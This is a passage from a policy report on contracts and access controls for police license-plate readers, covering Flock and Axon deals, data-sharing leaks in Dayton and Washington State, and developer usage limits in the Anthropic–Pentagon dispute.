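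The licence may also give the vendor its own right to share data. Stanley (2025), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, reports the findings of a records request by the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch to more than 80 police departments in the state. Flock's default agreement let the company disclose a department's data to federal and local agencies for "investigative purposes", even if the department had restricted access to its own officers. A chief who checked only the sharing settings would not have known this. Stanley cites no case in which Flock relied on the clause to override a restriction. Boston's police insisted on different wording and got it, so the term was negotiable, at least for a large customer.

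Austin had accepted much the same licence. Its council had limited retention to seven days and barred the police from using plate data to investigate immigration status, reproductive care or political activity. But the contract gave Flock a perpetual right to use and distribute "Aggregated Data", meaning anonymous data without personal identifying information, a term nobody had defined. If Flock removed the plate number but kept a photograph of a dented blue pickup, with the place and time, it might call that record anonymous and keep it permanently, even though a detective who knew the truck could still follow its owner. The auditor found a risk but no actual disclosure. The audit also assumed that Flock would have to give police any useful data they requested, which overstates the law, because a company can usually insist on a subpoena or warrant. The clause was still a problem because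 it let Flock share data without one.

A weak clause on disclosure might read:

> The City owns its data. The Vendor may use and disclose the data to support law enforcement and improve its services, and may retain anonymised data.

A strong one might read:

> The Vendor shall not disclose any plate number, image, or record of where a vehicle was and when to anyone outside the Department unless the Department's privacy officer directs that disclosure in writing. This clause also covers records from which plate numbers have been removed. The Vendor shall delete each record after seven days and every backup copy within 30 days. If a court orders disclosure, the Vendor shall tell the Department within one working day, unless the order forbids it.

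The strong version defines the data by what it contains, so the vendor cannot avoid the limits by calling the data anonymous. It also gives the city a chance to contest a subpoena. Motorola's contract in Los Angeles comes close, but its absolute ban names only ICE. Under the contract, a commander could therefore approve a disclosure to the Border Patrol, which is a separate agency.

A contract that limits what a vendor may do should also set the damages for breaking those limits. Police in Dayton, Ohio, found more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outsiders on data from the city's 72 cameras, according to *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (Rogelberg, 2026). Suppose a vendor had caused those searches by breaking a contract that set damages of $100 a search. It would owe more than $700,000. But if the contract also capped liability at a year's fees, as many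 software contracts do, and each camera cost $3,000 a year, the vendor would owe at most $216,000. American courts refuse to enforce a sum that looks like punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of loss, so the city should record how it calculated the damages.

Audit rights let the city check whether the vendor keeps its promises. Motorola's audit clause is useful, but it covers the company's privacy and security programme, not whether a particular officer searched for his wife. The contract must also ensure that the records needed for an audit are kept. Austin's police understood from Flock that it would keep scan metadata for 30 days, but when they went to collect it, they found only seven days' worth. The gaps in the data ran from half a day to several weeks, so the city's total of about 75 million scans is an estimate. A clause requiring a weekly export of scan counts and search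 records, without the plate data itself, would have prevented these gaps.

A breach-notice clause should define a breach as any access that the city did not authorise, including access without hacking. If a vendor mistakenly opens the city's cameras to 3,000 police departments, every outsider who searches them has a valid login, and the vendor may argue that nobody broke in. The notice period should start when the vendor first suspects a breach.

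The contract's limits must also cover companies that the city has not dealt with directly. A flow-down clause requires each party to impose the same limits on the next party in the chain. Los Angeles lacked one for its most widely used plate readers, Axon's cameras in about 1,500 police cars. Axon's software could not search by plate, so Axon arranged for officers to search the camera data through Flock's software. The inspector general found no written agreement with either company on how Flock should protect that data, and could not establish how much of it Flock could access. The city's firm terms with Axon therefore gave little protection once the data entered Flock's system.

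The police themselves share data with 15 other California agencies, under agreements that forbid those agencies from passing it on. This ban is also a flow-down clause, but the agreements require no audits, and the department does not regularly inspect its partners' searches.

Updates can undo a careful contract overnight. Researchers at the University of Washington reported in October 2025 that Flock had run a pilot programme through which federal agencies could reach local police data without the local agencies' knowledge or consent. In Oxnard, California, according to Rogelberg, city officials found that Flock had enabled a "nationwide query" that opened the police department's data to outsiders in spite of its settings. A typical weak clause would permit this:

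> The Vendor may update the service at any time. Continued use constitutes acceptance.

A stronger clause would require the city's consent:

> The Vendor shall give 60 days' written notice of any change that adds a class of user, a way of searching or a type of data. The Vendor shall not activate the change until the Department approves it in writing. Security fixes and changes that only narrow access may take effect at once. If the Vendor activates any other change without approval, the Department may end the contract and recover its fees for the remaining term.

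The clause requires only a switch that starts in the off position, not a separate product for each of several thousand customers, which vendors can fairly say they can't maintain. It makes an exception for changes that narrow access because a vendor's unilateral changes sometimes help, as Flock's shorter retention period did. A city that demanded a vote on every update could delay such improvements.

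Exit terms often get little attention at signing and cause trouble later. On 16 November 2026, San Diego's council voted unanimously to withdraw its police department's authority to use Flock, after news that the department had used plate readers to track one of its officers in an internal investigation. (The department denies misuse.) KPBS reported in *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) that the cameras stayed up because they are physically connected to streetlight equipment from another company, Ubicquia, and the city first needs a formal agreement with Flock on removing them. A good exit clause sets separate dates for switching off the cameras, taking them down, and deleting the data, and specifies who pays. It should apply when a contract expires as well as when the city cancels it.

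### What Los Angeles asked for, and what it got

The Los Angeles police sent Flock draft terms two months before their agreement was due to end, according to GovTech's *LAPD Takes Another Look at ALPRs, Hones Counter-Drone Response*. The draft gave the department ownership of every image, record and piece of metadata, barred Flock from selling, publishing, disclosing or sharing any of it or using it to train AI, and required Flock to report a data breach in writing within 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD renegotiating deal with Flock Safety to access company's license plate readers* (2026). The city also sought civil penalties if data reached agencies that did not comply with state and local law, as Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* reported.

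Flock answered with a letter of intent and a few edits. The two sides still disagreed on breach notice and audit rights, and the department announced that it would let the agreement lapse on 11 July 2026. According to the inspector general's dates, the 2023 memorandum had already expired in June, and the memorandum for the 50 loaned cameras had a six-month term that would have ended in July 2025. The police seem to have kept using those cameras for about a year without a current agreement. California's state auditor had already told the department in 2020 to add data safeguards to its plate-reader contracts.

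Part of the explanation may be that many of the cameras cost the police nothing. The 50 in Pacific Palisades were a loan after the January 2025 fire, and the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a charity, bought another 49 with money from homeowners' associations. Purchasing rules often apply only above a certain price, so police can acquire a surveillance system as a gift without the scrutiny a large contract would get. The inspector general recommended that the Police Commission, the department's civilian board, approve every vendor agreement regardless of cost. KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026) reported that the commission accepted the recommendation on 14 July.

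Letting the agreement lapse, the department's strongest threat, ended police access to the data but did not stop Flock's 138 cameras from recording drivers' movements. A police commander told the commission that investigators could obtain the stored data later if the two sides signed a new contract. Flock called the dispute a matter of "misconceptions" and said it hoped to resume the partnership.

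More than three months later there was still no deal. The Los Angeles Times' *Amid Flock backlash, LAPD moves forward with license plate readers* (2026) reported on 29 October that the police remained willing to return to Flock if it accepted more safeguards, and that Axon had said it would abide by the department's terms. The newspaper's *LAPD's $235-million deal with license plate reader company put on hold* (2026) reported that the city council had voted 10–4 earlier that month to send a ten-year, $235 million Axon contract back to the Police Commission, partly to give itself time to study the safeguards. By the end of the month, the newspaper described a $235 million contract as secured, and the council had approved a separate trial of Axon plate readers on streetlights.

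Claro Sports' *LAPD instalará cámaras lectoras de placas en postes de luz* reports that the trial will last three months and cost the city nothing. The city and the police will own the images, plate reads, metadata and any derived results. Axon must also accept audit logs and yearly independent security tests. These terms address several of the inspector general's complaints and suggest that a large vendor can accept what the department asked of Flock. But they come from a single secondary report, and Axon has a strong incentive to agree to them while it is competing for the city's business. Ubicquia, whose equipment has complicated San Diego's exit, will install the cameras on the streetlights, so Los Angeles should settle the removal terms before installation begins.

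### Vendors' answers before signing

A city can write good contract terms only if it knows what it is buying, and it usually has to ask the vendor. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, publishes a standard "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions for vendors about how an AI product works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how useful the answers are. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government, and two researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets from one to three against a published transparency rubric.

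Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets, probably including many of the same ones, gave no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a measure of performance. The numbers that vendors did give were often uninformative. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and no vendor reported a test on publicly available data.

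The interviews help explain the pattern. Officials wanted to use the sheets to judge quality and risk, while vendors tended to see them as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable register. Vendors also worried about legal exposure and about competitors reading their answers. The sample includes only vendors who chose to take part, and most products in the published examples handle tasks such as permits and residents' questions rather than policing, so police vendors might do better or worse. But they have the same incentive to describe their products favourably, and a city has even more reason to care about error rates when a mistake can lead an officer to point a gun at a driver.

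Kuehnert and colleagues see the sheets as the start of a conversation that other kinds of evaluation should continue. A contract can go further by turning the important answers into warranties. If a salesman claims that the cameras read 98% of plates correctly, the city can attach the claim to the contract, specify the lighting and the test set, and reserve the right to repeat the test after each update. Otherwise the claim may be unenforceable, because many contracts exclude anything the vendor said before signing. Vendors may say less in public if they know their answers will bind them, so the city should put the detailed figures in a confidential annex that its auditor can read.

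### How a developer's terms reach an officer

The developer may also impose limits through its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its product. A vendor that builds on the product must accept the policy even if no police department asked for it.

One of the clearest examples for police is Microsoft's code of conduct for Azure OpenAI, a service that rents out OpenAI's models to other businesses. The version revised in May 2024 bars customers from using the service for facial recognition "by or for" a police department in the United States. For police worldwide, it also forbids real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

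The word "for" extends the American ban to a contractor that runs the search on behalf of the police. Otherwise the ban is narrow. It covers only faces, so it does not affect plate readers, and police can still use the same models for other work. In 2024, for example, Axon launched Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio, on Microsoft's service. A police force outside the United States could use the service to match faces from a fixed camera without breaking either rule, although other terms or local law might prohibit it. The term "police department" may also not cover a county sheriff or a federal immigration agency.

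Suppose an officer pastes a suspect's photograph into a report-writing tool built on this service and asks who the man is. The officer has no agreement with Microsoft, so its ban applies to him only if the vendor, which accepted Microsoft's terms, repeated the ban in its contract with the city and the chief then made it a department order. If the vendor left it out, the officer may not have broken any department rule. The chief can discipline him only for breaking department rules, and Microsoft can act only against its customer, the vendor.

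Microsoft's main sanction is to suspend the vendor's account, and it has cut off a government customer before, an Israeli military unit in 2025. But suspending a vendor over one officer's photograph would disable the product for every department that uses it, so Microsoft is unlikely to do it for a small breach. Microsoft may not even learn of the breach, since officers use its service through the vendor's system. The vendor can prevent the breach more easily by removing the option to upload a photograph.

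A city should not rely on the developer's policy, because the developer can change it without asking the city. If the council approved a system partly because Microsoft forbids a certain use, the city's contract should repeat the ban in full, with its date, and keep it in force even if Microsoft later changes its policy.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A usage policy also fails if the customer is strong enough to reject it. The largest test so far is the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The disputed uses included surveillance of Americans.

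The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's version of events, as set out in a court petition. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to government. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department would not accept those two, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. The label blocked defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which went well beyond ending a purchase.

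Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts, with opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: struck the designation down | 25 September 2026: upheld the designation 2–1, Henderson dissenting |
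| Effect | A permanent injunction against the designation and related enforcement | The department may order Anthropic products out of its contracts |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority, Katsas and Rao, read "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. They also held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. On that reasoning, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task runs the same risk as one that forbids the task in its contract.

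The department had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the statute requires. The majority called this a harmless error because a response would not have changed the decision. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a hearing, which is to let the other side try to change the decision. The courts also differed on why the department had acted. Judge Lin found that the department had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights, while the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that it had made the section 4713 designation because the company refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

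On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that a law against hostile foreign actors could now be used against any supplier. It also challenged the skipped procedure and the finding on retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled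 on the request, and three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

OpenAI instead announced an agreement at the end of February 2026 that let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. Published extracts of the agreement barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also kept its own safety software in place and supplied the models only through the cloud.

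OpenAI's limits cover nearly the same subjects as Anthropic's, but OpenAI tied its weapons limit to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI said that its contract fixed the relevant rules as they stood at signing, so that the department could not loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. That claim can't be checked without the full contract, which OpenAI did not publish. A city that refers to a law or policy in a contract should give the date of the version it means, to avoid the same doubt.

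The government argues that voters elect it, and that Congress and the courts decide what it may lawfully do. A company that adds its own list of forbidden uses would then be making defence policy without answering to anyone outside the company. The government also argues that "mass surveillance" has no settled definition, so somebody has to interpret it, and an officer in an emergency should not have to consult a supplier. A department with hundreds of suppliers could face hundreds of such lists. If a developer has trained a limit into the model, commanders may not learn exactly where it lies until the model refuses an urgent task.

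Anthropic's side can answer that a supplier who refuses to provide a use does not prevent it, because the government can still buy another model or build its own. "Lawful" can also be a weak standard when technology changes faster than legislation. American agencies have bought location data from brokers that they might have needed a warrant to demand from a phone company, and AI makes it easy to combine such purchases into a record of millions of people's lives. The developer may also know better than its customer where the model is unreliable. A manufacturer that thinks a part is unsafe for aircraft can refuse to sell it for that purpose, and few people would consider the refusal an attempt to take over military decisions.

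Both arguments can be right about the sale itself, since either side may refuse terms it dislikes. They conflict over what the government may do next. The government's argument justifies buying from OpenAI instead, but excluding Claude from contractors' work also requires a risk that Anthropic's limits could affect military operations through a contractor's product. That risk is plausible for software that runs a weapon, but much less so when a contractor uses Claude to write invoices.

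The answer matters for policing because section 4713 also gives its powers to the heads of other federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security could, in principle, use them against a developer that refuses to let immigration officers run facial recognition. A city police department that dislikes a developer's limits has no comparable power and can only buy from another developer.

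## Deciding which agencies and users get access

Access control, the technical rules that decide who can see or do what in a system, applies before a search happens, while supervisors and auditors usually act afterwards. It also works on officers in other towns, whom the city's own chief cannot discipline. A contract can reserve a city's license plate records for certain people, but those officers will never read it, so the limit affects them only if their logins stop working.

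### From the agency to the single search

A department that opens its plate readers to others has to make seven decisions, which run from the whole agency down to one search:

1. Vet the agency. Find out which laws bind it, whether it has agreements with federal immigration authorities, and who there will answer for misuse. A named commander should sign the terms before anybody switches on the sharing.
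2. Prove each user's identity, with one login per person and a second factor such as a code from a phone. If a whole shift uses one password, nobody can say later who ran a search.
3. Assign a role that matches the user's job.
4. Limit the purpose, place and time. A burglary detective might get the county's cameras for the past seven days, and a nationwide search might require a kidnapping.
5. Require a case number or offence type, and check the number against the department's case files. Otherwise an officer can type "123".
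6. Require a second approver for sensitive searches, such as those on a journalist, a police employee or one car's movements over a month. In an emergency the approval can follow within a day.
7. Let access expire unless a supervisor renews it, and end it when the officer changes jobs.

The sixth step, approving searches, takes the most staff time. If a department runs 100 searches a day and each approval takes five minutes, approving all of them would take more than eight hours a day, while approving only the most sensitive 5% would take 25 minutes.

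The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) already does much of this for its own databases, which supply many of the stolen-car and wanted-person entries on police watchlists. Its Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy binds state agencies, local agencies and private contractors. The FBI deals mainly with one lead agency in each state, which is responsible for the local departments under it. Contractors sign a standard addendum. Staff with access to unencrypted data must pass a fingerprint check and take training. Users must log in with more than one factor, and agencies must review accounts every year and disable any left idle for 90 days. The FBI audits the lead agencies at least every three years, and the lead agencies audit the local departments.

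This arrangement reaches thousands of departments through about fifty direct relationships. The threat of disconnection is serious because no police department can do without the FBI's records. But the policy mostly does not cover the plate scans that a city collects itself. A vendor's compliance shows that it has screened its staff and secured its servers, but not which towns can search whose cameras.

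The policy is also much better at verifying users' identities than their reasons for searching. The Associated Press reported in 2016 that officers and other employees had resigned or been fired or suspended more than 325 times in three years for misusing confidential police databases, and nearly all of them presumably had valid logins.

### Roles, attributes and purposes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job. A patrol officer might receive alerts and search the past day of records for a license plate, while a detective might search 30 days of records and a payroll clerk might have no access. This is easy to administer because the personnel office already knows who is a detective. But role-based permissions don't restrict the purpose of a search, so a detective could use the same access to look for a robber or for his former wife.

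Attribute-based access control uses facts about the user, the record and the circumstances to decide each request separately. A department could allow a search only if the officer is on duty, the camera is in his county and the record is less than a week old. The facts have to come from a source the officer can't edit, such as the duty roster. Even if every fact is right, the system will allow a search by an officer who meets these conditions but is running a licence plate as a favour to somebody without access.

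Purpose-based access control labels data with its permitted purposes and requires each user to state a purpose. Flock introduced a crude version for Illinois cameras in June 2025, after it found outside agencies searching them for forbidden reasons. Its software now excludes those cameras from any search whose typed reason suggests immigration enforcement or reproductive care. But an officer can retype the reason as "investigation". Critics in Ohio complained about the same weakness, according to WVXU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026).

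Even an honest reason for a search sometimes doesn't establish its purpose. In May 2025 the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched cameras across the country, including those in Prosser, Washington, and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the woman's family feared she was hurt, that deputies looked for her as a missing person, and that she was never under criminal investigation. But later reporting showed that officers had considered criminal charges against her, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. The officers may have been trying both to find her and to investigate her, and a rule that allows one purpose and forbids the other wouldn't determine whether the search was allowed.

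Better evidence of a search's purpose has to come from something other than what the officer types in. If the software confirms that the case exists and that the officer is working on it, a dishonest officer needs a real case as cover. A colleague on that case may then notice a search for an unrelated license plate. These checks make lying harder, but they don't prove that the stated purpose is true.

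### Four bodies and three authorised grants

You can draw data sharing as a graph, with a point for each agency and an arrow for each grant of access. A chief usually looks only at the arrows that leave her own department, but her data can follow later arrows to agencies she never granted access.

Suppose a city's ordinance lets police share plate data with other local police but not with immigration authorities. The city lets the county sheriff search its cameras. The sheriff's policy allows him to share results with his regional drug task force, so he puts them in its case files. The task force's founding agreement gives a federal homeland security office access to those files. Each body was authorized to give the access it gave, but the federal office can now see where a city resident parked, and the city's list of partners still shows only the sheriff. San Francisco's plate data leaked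 in two steps rather than three.

With a ban on onward access, the first grant lets the sheriff search city records for his own cases, but not share them or search them for anyone else without the city's written consent. Putting the results in the task force's files would then break the terms, so the federal office would have to ask the city, which could refuse. The ban should cover searches for others as well as copies, because an officer can read out a location over the telephone without sharing a file.

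Software can help enforce a ban on passing records to other agencies by marking each record with its origin and blocking exports, but it cannot stop someone from sharing the information by phone. The ban also slows legitimate joint work, so it may need an emergency exception with notice to the city the next day. The FBI's CJIS policy is less strict with the FBI's own data. It requires an agency to log the release when it passes records to another authorised agency outside their normal exchange agreements.

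The ban on partners passing results to other agencies matters more as the number of partners grows. If a city has 30 users and shares with ten agencies of 50 users each, 530 people can search its cameras. If each partner may then pass results to ten more agencies of the same size, with no overlap, another 5,000 people can obtain the data.

| | With a ban on onward access | Without one |
|---|---|---|
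| People who can obtain the data | 530 | up to 5,530 |
| Added by an eleventh partner | 50 | up to 550 |
| Expected cases of misuse a year, if one person in 1,000 misuses the data | about 0.5 | up to 5.5 |

Real agencies share many of the same partners, so the right-hand column is a ceiling. The left-hand column assumes that everybody obeys the ban.

Flock also offers a setting, National Lookup, that creates thousands of sharing links between agencies at once. An agency that joins lets the other members search its cameras for any complete plate number. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its law-enforcement customers had joined, the ACLU reports. The ACLU also cites records from Virginia, where outside agencies searched drivers' histories more than seven million times in 12 months.

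### Three routes into Washington State's cameras

Washington State's Keep Washington Working law restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement. In July 2025 the university researchers requested sharing lists and search logs from 48 agencies in the state known to use Flock. They reported in October that 35 had supplied records, but elsewhere the study gives the number as 31, which matches its table. The table has logs of outside searches for only 22 agencies. Five cities refused to release their logs of these searches, arguing that they were not public records because nobody at the agency had ever reviewed them.

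UWCHR found three routes by which federal agencies obtained the data:

- Direct sharing, which the study calls the "front door". At least eight agencies had named the US Border Patrol as a partner at some point in 2025.
- Access without the agency's explicit grant, or the "back door". The Border Patrol had searched the cameras of at least ten police departments whose sharing lists did not include it.
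- Searches made for federal agents, or the "side door". A user at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches on 23 May 2025 with the reason "ICE". Five other departments ran searches that appeared to be for Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency then heavily engaged in deportations, or for the postal inspectors.

In all, the Border Patrol had searched the cameras of 17 of the 22 agencies. Police elsewhere in the country had also made thousands of searches with reasons such as "immigration" or "criminal alien", and these appeared in 19 of the 22 logs.

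The ten departments may have ticked the box for National Lookup without realising that the Border Patrol was a member. The researchers could not see whether they had ticked it, but this seems likelier than the secret access that "back door" suggests, which the records do not prove. Flock later announced that it had removed federal agencies from its statewide and national lookups, so they must have been included before. Drivers lost the same privacy either way, but the explanation affects the remedy. If the departments misunderstood the setting, they need a clear list of the agencies it gives access to, whereas secret access would call for limits on the vendor.

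The study also suggests, less convincingly, that the three agencies with no recorded exposure avoided it by sharing only within the state. But its table lists out-of-state partners for one of them, the Kittitas County sheriff, whose log covers only one month. Renton's sharing list had no out-of-state partners, and the Border Patrol still searched its cameras.

The counts are also not estimates for the whole state, since the researchers could study only agencies that answered. Border Patrol gave reasons such as drug trafficking for some searches, and Washington's law may allow police to help with those. The logs do show that a sharing list can be a poor guide to actual access. Renton's list named 91 organisations whose data its officers could use, but their searches covered as many as 6,511 networks.

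Yakima's police department had two sharing reports from the same day. The detailed one showed that sharing with the Border Patrol began on 19 May 2025 at 6:03 p.m., but the shorter one left the Border Patrol out. An agency that wants to check which agencies it shares with should therefore ask the vendor for the full list, with dates, and compare it with the log.

### Flock's federal pilots

Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) gives the dates of seven trials for federal agencies. The company says the trials let prospective customers test the product before signing a contract.

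| Agency | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 21 July 2021 | 14 July 2023 |
| National Park Service, Tennessee | 17 September 2021 | 4 December 2024 |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, Louisville | 23 August 2022 | 19 May 2025 |
| The same bureau, Nashville | February 2023 | 23 June 2025 |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service | 2 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| Homeland Security Investigations | 3 March 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
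| Customs and Border Protection | 9 May 2025 | 24 August 2025 |

The Border Patrol is part of Customs and Border Protection, and the dates of that last trial exactly match the period of the Border Patrol searches in the Washington logs. Data from three police departments showed the agency regularly searching more than 80,000 cameras during the trial, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Flock's network was not much larger than that at the time. One of the departments said it had not known that it was sharing with the agency.

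Flock replies that customers control their data. In a statement on 19 June 2025, Langley called cooperation with federal agencies "a local decision" and denied that there was a back door. He did not mention the Customs and Border Protection trial, which had been running for almost six weeks. After journalists in Colorado uncovered the trial in August, Flock conceded that it had "communicated poorly" and had unintentionally given out inaccurate information, and it ended its federal trials. In 2026 it still maintained that it cannot override a customer's choice about federal access.

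The reply is partly right. Eight Washington agencies had chosen the Border Patrol by name, and the Yakima deputy typed "ICE" without any vendor requiring it. But when a department shares with a national group, Flock decides who belongs to that group. In August 2025, for example, it removed every federal body. A customer controls access only if it can see the members before it joins and is told about new ones before they start searching.

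### Dayton's rule and Dayton's switch

Dayton, Ohio, had adopted a procedure close to what a careful lawyer would recommend. The Dayton Police Department's *ALPR Impact Report* (2022) limited data sharing to local and state law enforcement. Before each new partner got access, a commander at that agency had to sign a promise not to use the data for immigration enforcement or pass it to agencies whose main purpose is enforcing immigration law. The Dayton major in charge of support services, or someone the major chose, then had to approve the partner. The police would then notify the City Commission through a memo to the city manager.

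The police carried out none of the three safeguards. Somebody had enabled a network-sharing feature that opened the data far more widely than the city intended, and the feature worked without a signed promise or a memo. The officer responsible was the former head of support services, who had helped to write the safeguards and present them to the commission. WVXU's *Dayton suspends automated license plate readers after 'egregious' data sharing violations* (2026) quotes the police chief, Kamran Afzal, calling it "user error". That description is fair but incomplete, because one person could both approve partners and leave the sharing feature on, and nobody compared the partners in the software with those in the paperwork.

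In October 2025 a new major took over support services and noticed more sharing than he expected. The department turned off sharing outside Ohio in November, cut off federal agencies in January 2026 and ended all sharing by 7 April, according to WVXU and WHIO. The public learned of the sharing on 1 May.

In January, the police asked for 27 more plate readers. At a meeting about the request, Afzal told commissioners and residents that Dayton shared data with local police in Ohio and would not share it with any federal agency, according to Dayton Daily News' *Dayton adding 27 more license plate readers*. His department had known of the problem since October. WHIO's *Dayton hires outside law firm to investigate Flock camera misuse* (2026) quotes Commissioner Darius Beckham calling the January request negligent for that reason. The commission sets the rules, but it could not control the system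 effectively without knowing about the problem.

The log shows roughly 7,100 immigration-related searches by outsiders, but not how many led to disclosures. Each search appears in the log of every agency whose cameras it covers, even if none of those cameras photographed the car. Yakima County's two "ICE" searches covered 89 networks, so they could have left as many as 178 entries. Flock's audit logs record what an officer searched for but not what came back. Dayton's police said that the requests were not specific to the city and that they could not confirm whether any data was returned.

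If, for illustration, 2% of the plates had passed a Dayton camera within the period searched, about 142 of the 7,100 searches would have disclosed something. Some searches may also have repeated the same plate. But the count omits searches for immigration cases where the officer typed "investigation", so the true number of disclosures could in principle be higher than 7,100, though it could also be far lower. The figure is good evidence that the wrong people had access, which the city's rule was meant to prevent, but it doesn't show whether anyone saw a particular driver's movements.

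A city could prevent a repeat by requiring two people to approve any change to sharing settings, and by having someone outside the police check each month that the software's list of partners matches the signed promises. The monthly check takes an hour with a few dozen partners.

### What Flock changed, and what remains optional

Flock changed its access settings repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The dates below come from Flock Safety's own list.

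| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | No National Lookup for California agencies | Imposed by Flock |
| June 2025 | Keyword blocks on immigration and reproductive-health searches in Illinois and Colorado | Imposed; extended to several other states later |
| July 2025 | In Virginia, a case number for every search and no out-of-state sharing | Imposed |
| July 2025 | Elsewhere, compulsory case numbers and fixed lists of search reasons | Optional for each agency |
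| August 2025 | Federal bodies removed from statewide and national lookups; they can only share one-to-one | Imposed everywhere |
| November 2025 | Keyword blocks available to any agency in the country | Optional |
| December 2025 | An offence type, from a standard FBI list, for every search | Imposed everywhere |
| January 2026 | A single switch to turn off all federal sharing | Optional |
| February 2026 | A notice about state laws after login | Imposed, but only a notice |

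Flock announced shorter retention periods and mandatory flagging in August 2026 after reports of abuse by officers, according to WHIO's *Flock updates safeguards after reports of improper use of cameras* (2026).

Removing federal agencies from the lookups is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it does not depend on what users type. The offence type makes logs easier to sort, but an officer can select a false offence as easily as he can type a false reason. Outside Virginia, an agency can still leave case numbers optional, and none of the changes Flock lists would check a number against a case file. Local police who search on behalf of federal agents also remain a problem, because their logins are valid.

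The experience of Columbus, Ohio, shows roughly what the optional settings can do. Its police counted 15,577 possibly immigration-related searches among the 19.6 million searches of the city's data since November 2023. Columbus officers made only 20 of the 15,577. The department turned on the keyword blocks in December 2025 and later withdrew from national sharing. It also asked Flock to let it exclude agencies with "287(g)" agreements, under which local officers take on federal immigration powers. In July 2026 the mayor ended statewide sharing too. WVXU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports Deputy Chief Tim Myers as saying that about 300 of the searches would have remained if all of these steps had been in force from the start.

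That would be a 98% reduction. The estimate comes from the police, who want to keep the cameras, and it assumes that officers would have kept typing the same words after the software began blocking them. Ending statewide sharing also shuts out a detective in the next county who is investigating an ordinary burglary, and Columbus published no estimate of how many useful searches would be lost.

### What a changed default did at the FBI

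The best evidence that settings change behaviour comes from a system unrelated to plates. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The collection includes messages to and from Americans, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name or email address if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

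Until 2021, some FBI search tools included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so staff searched it without meaning to. A police chief who joins a national lookup might similarly give the Border Patrol access without meaning to. In June 2021 the FBI made users opt in to searching the data and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. It later required a written justification before staff could open the contents found by searching for an American, and the deputy director's approval for some especially sensitive searches. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly all searches for Americans in advance.

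The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the number of searches for Americans each year, counted from December to November. In 2023, it stopped counting repeated searches for the same term.

| Year to November | Every search counted | Repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |

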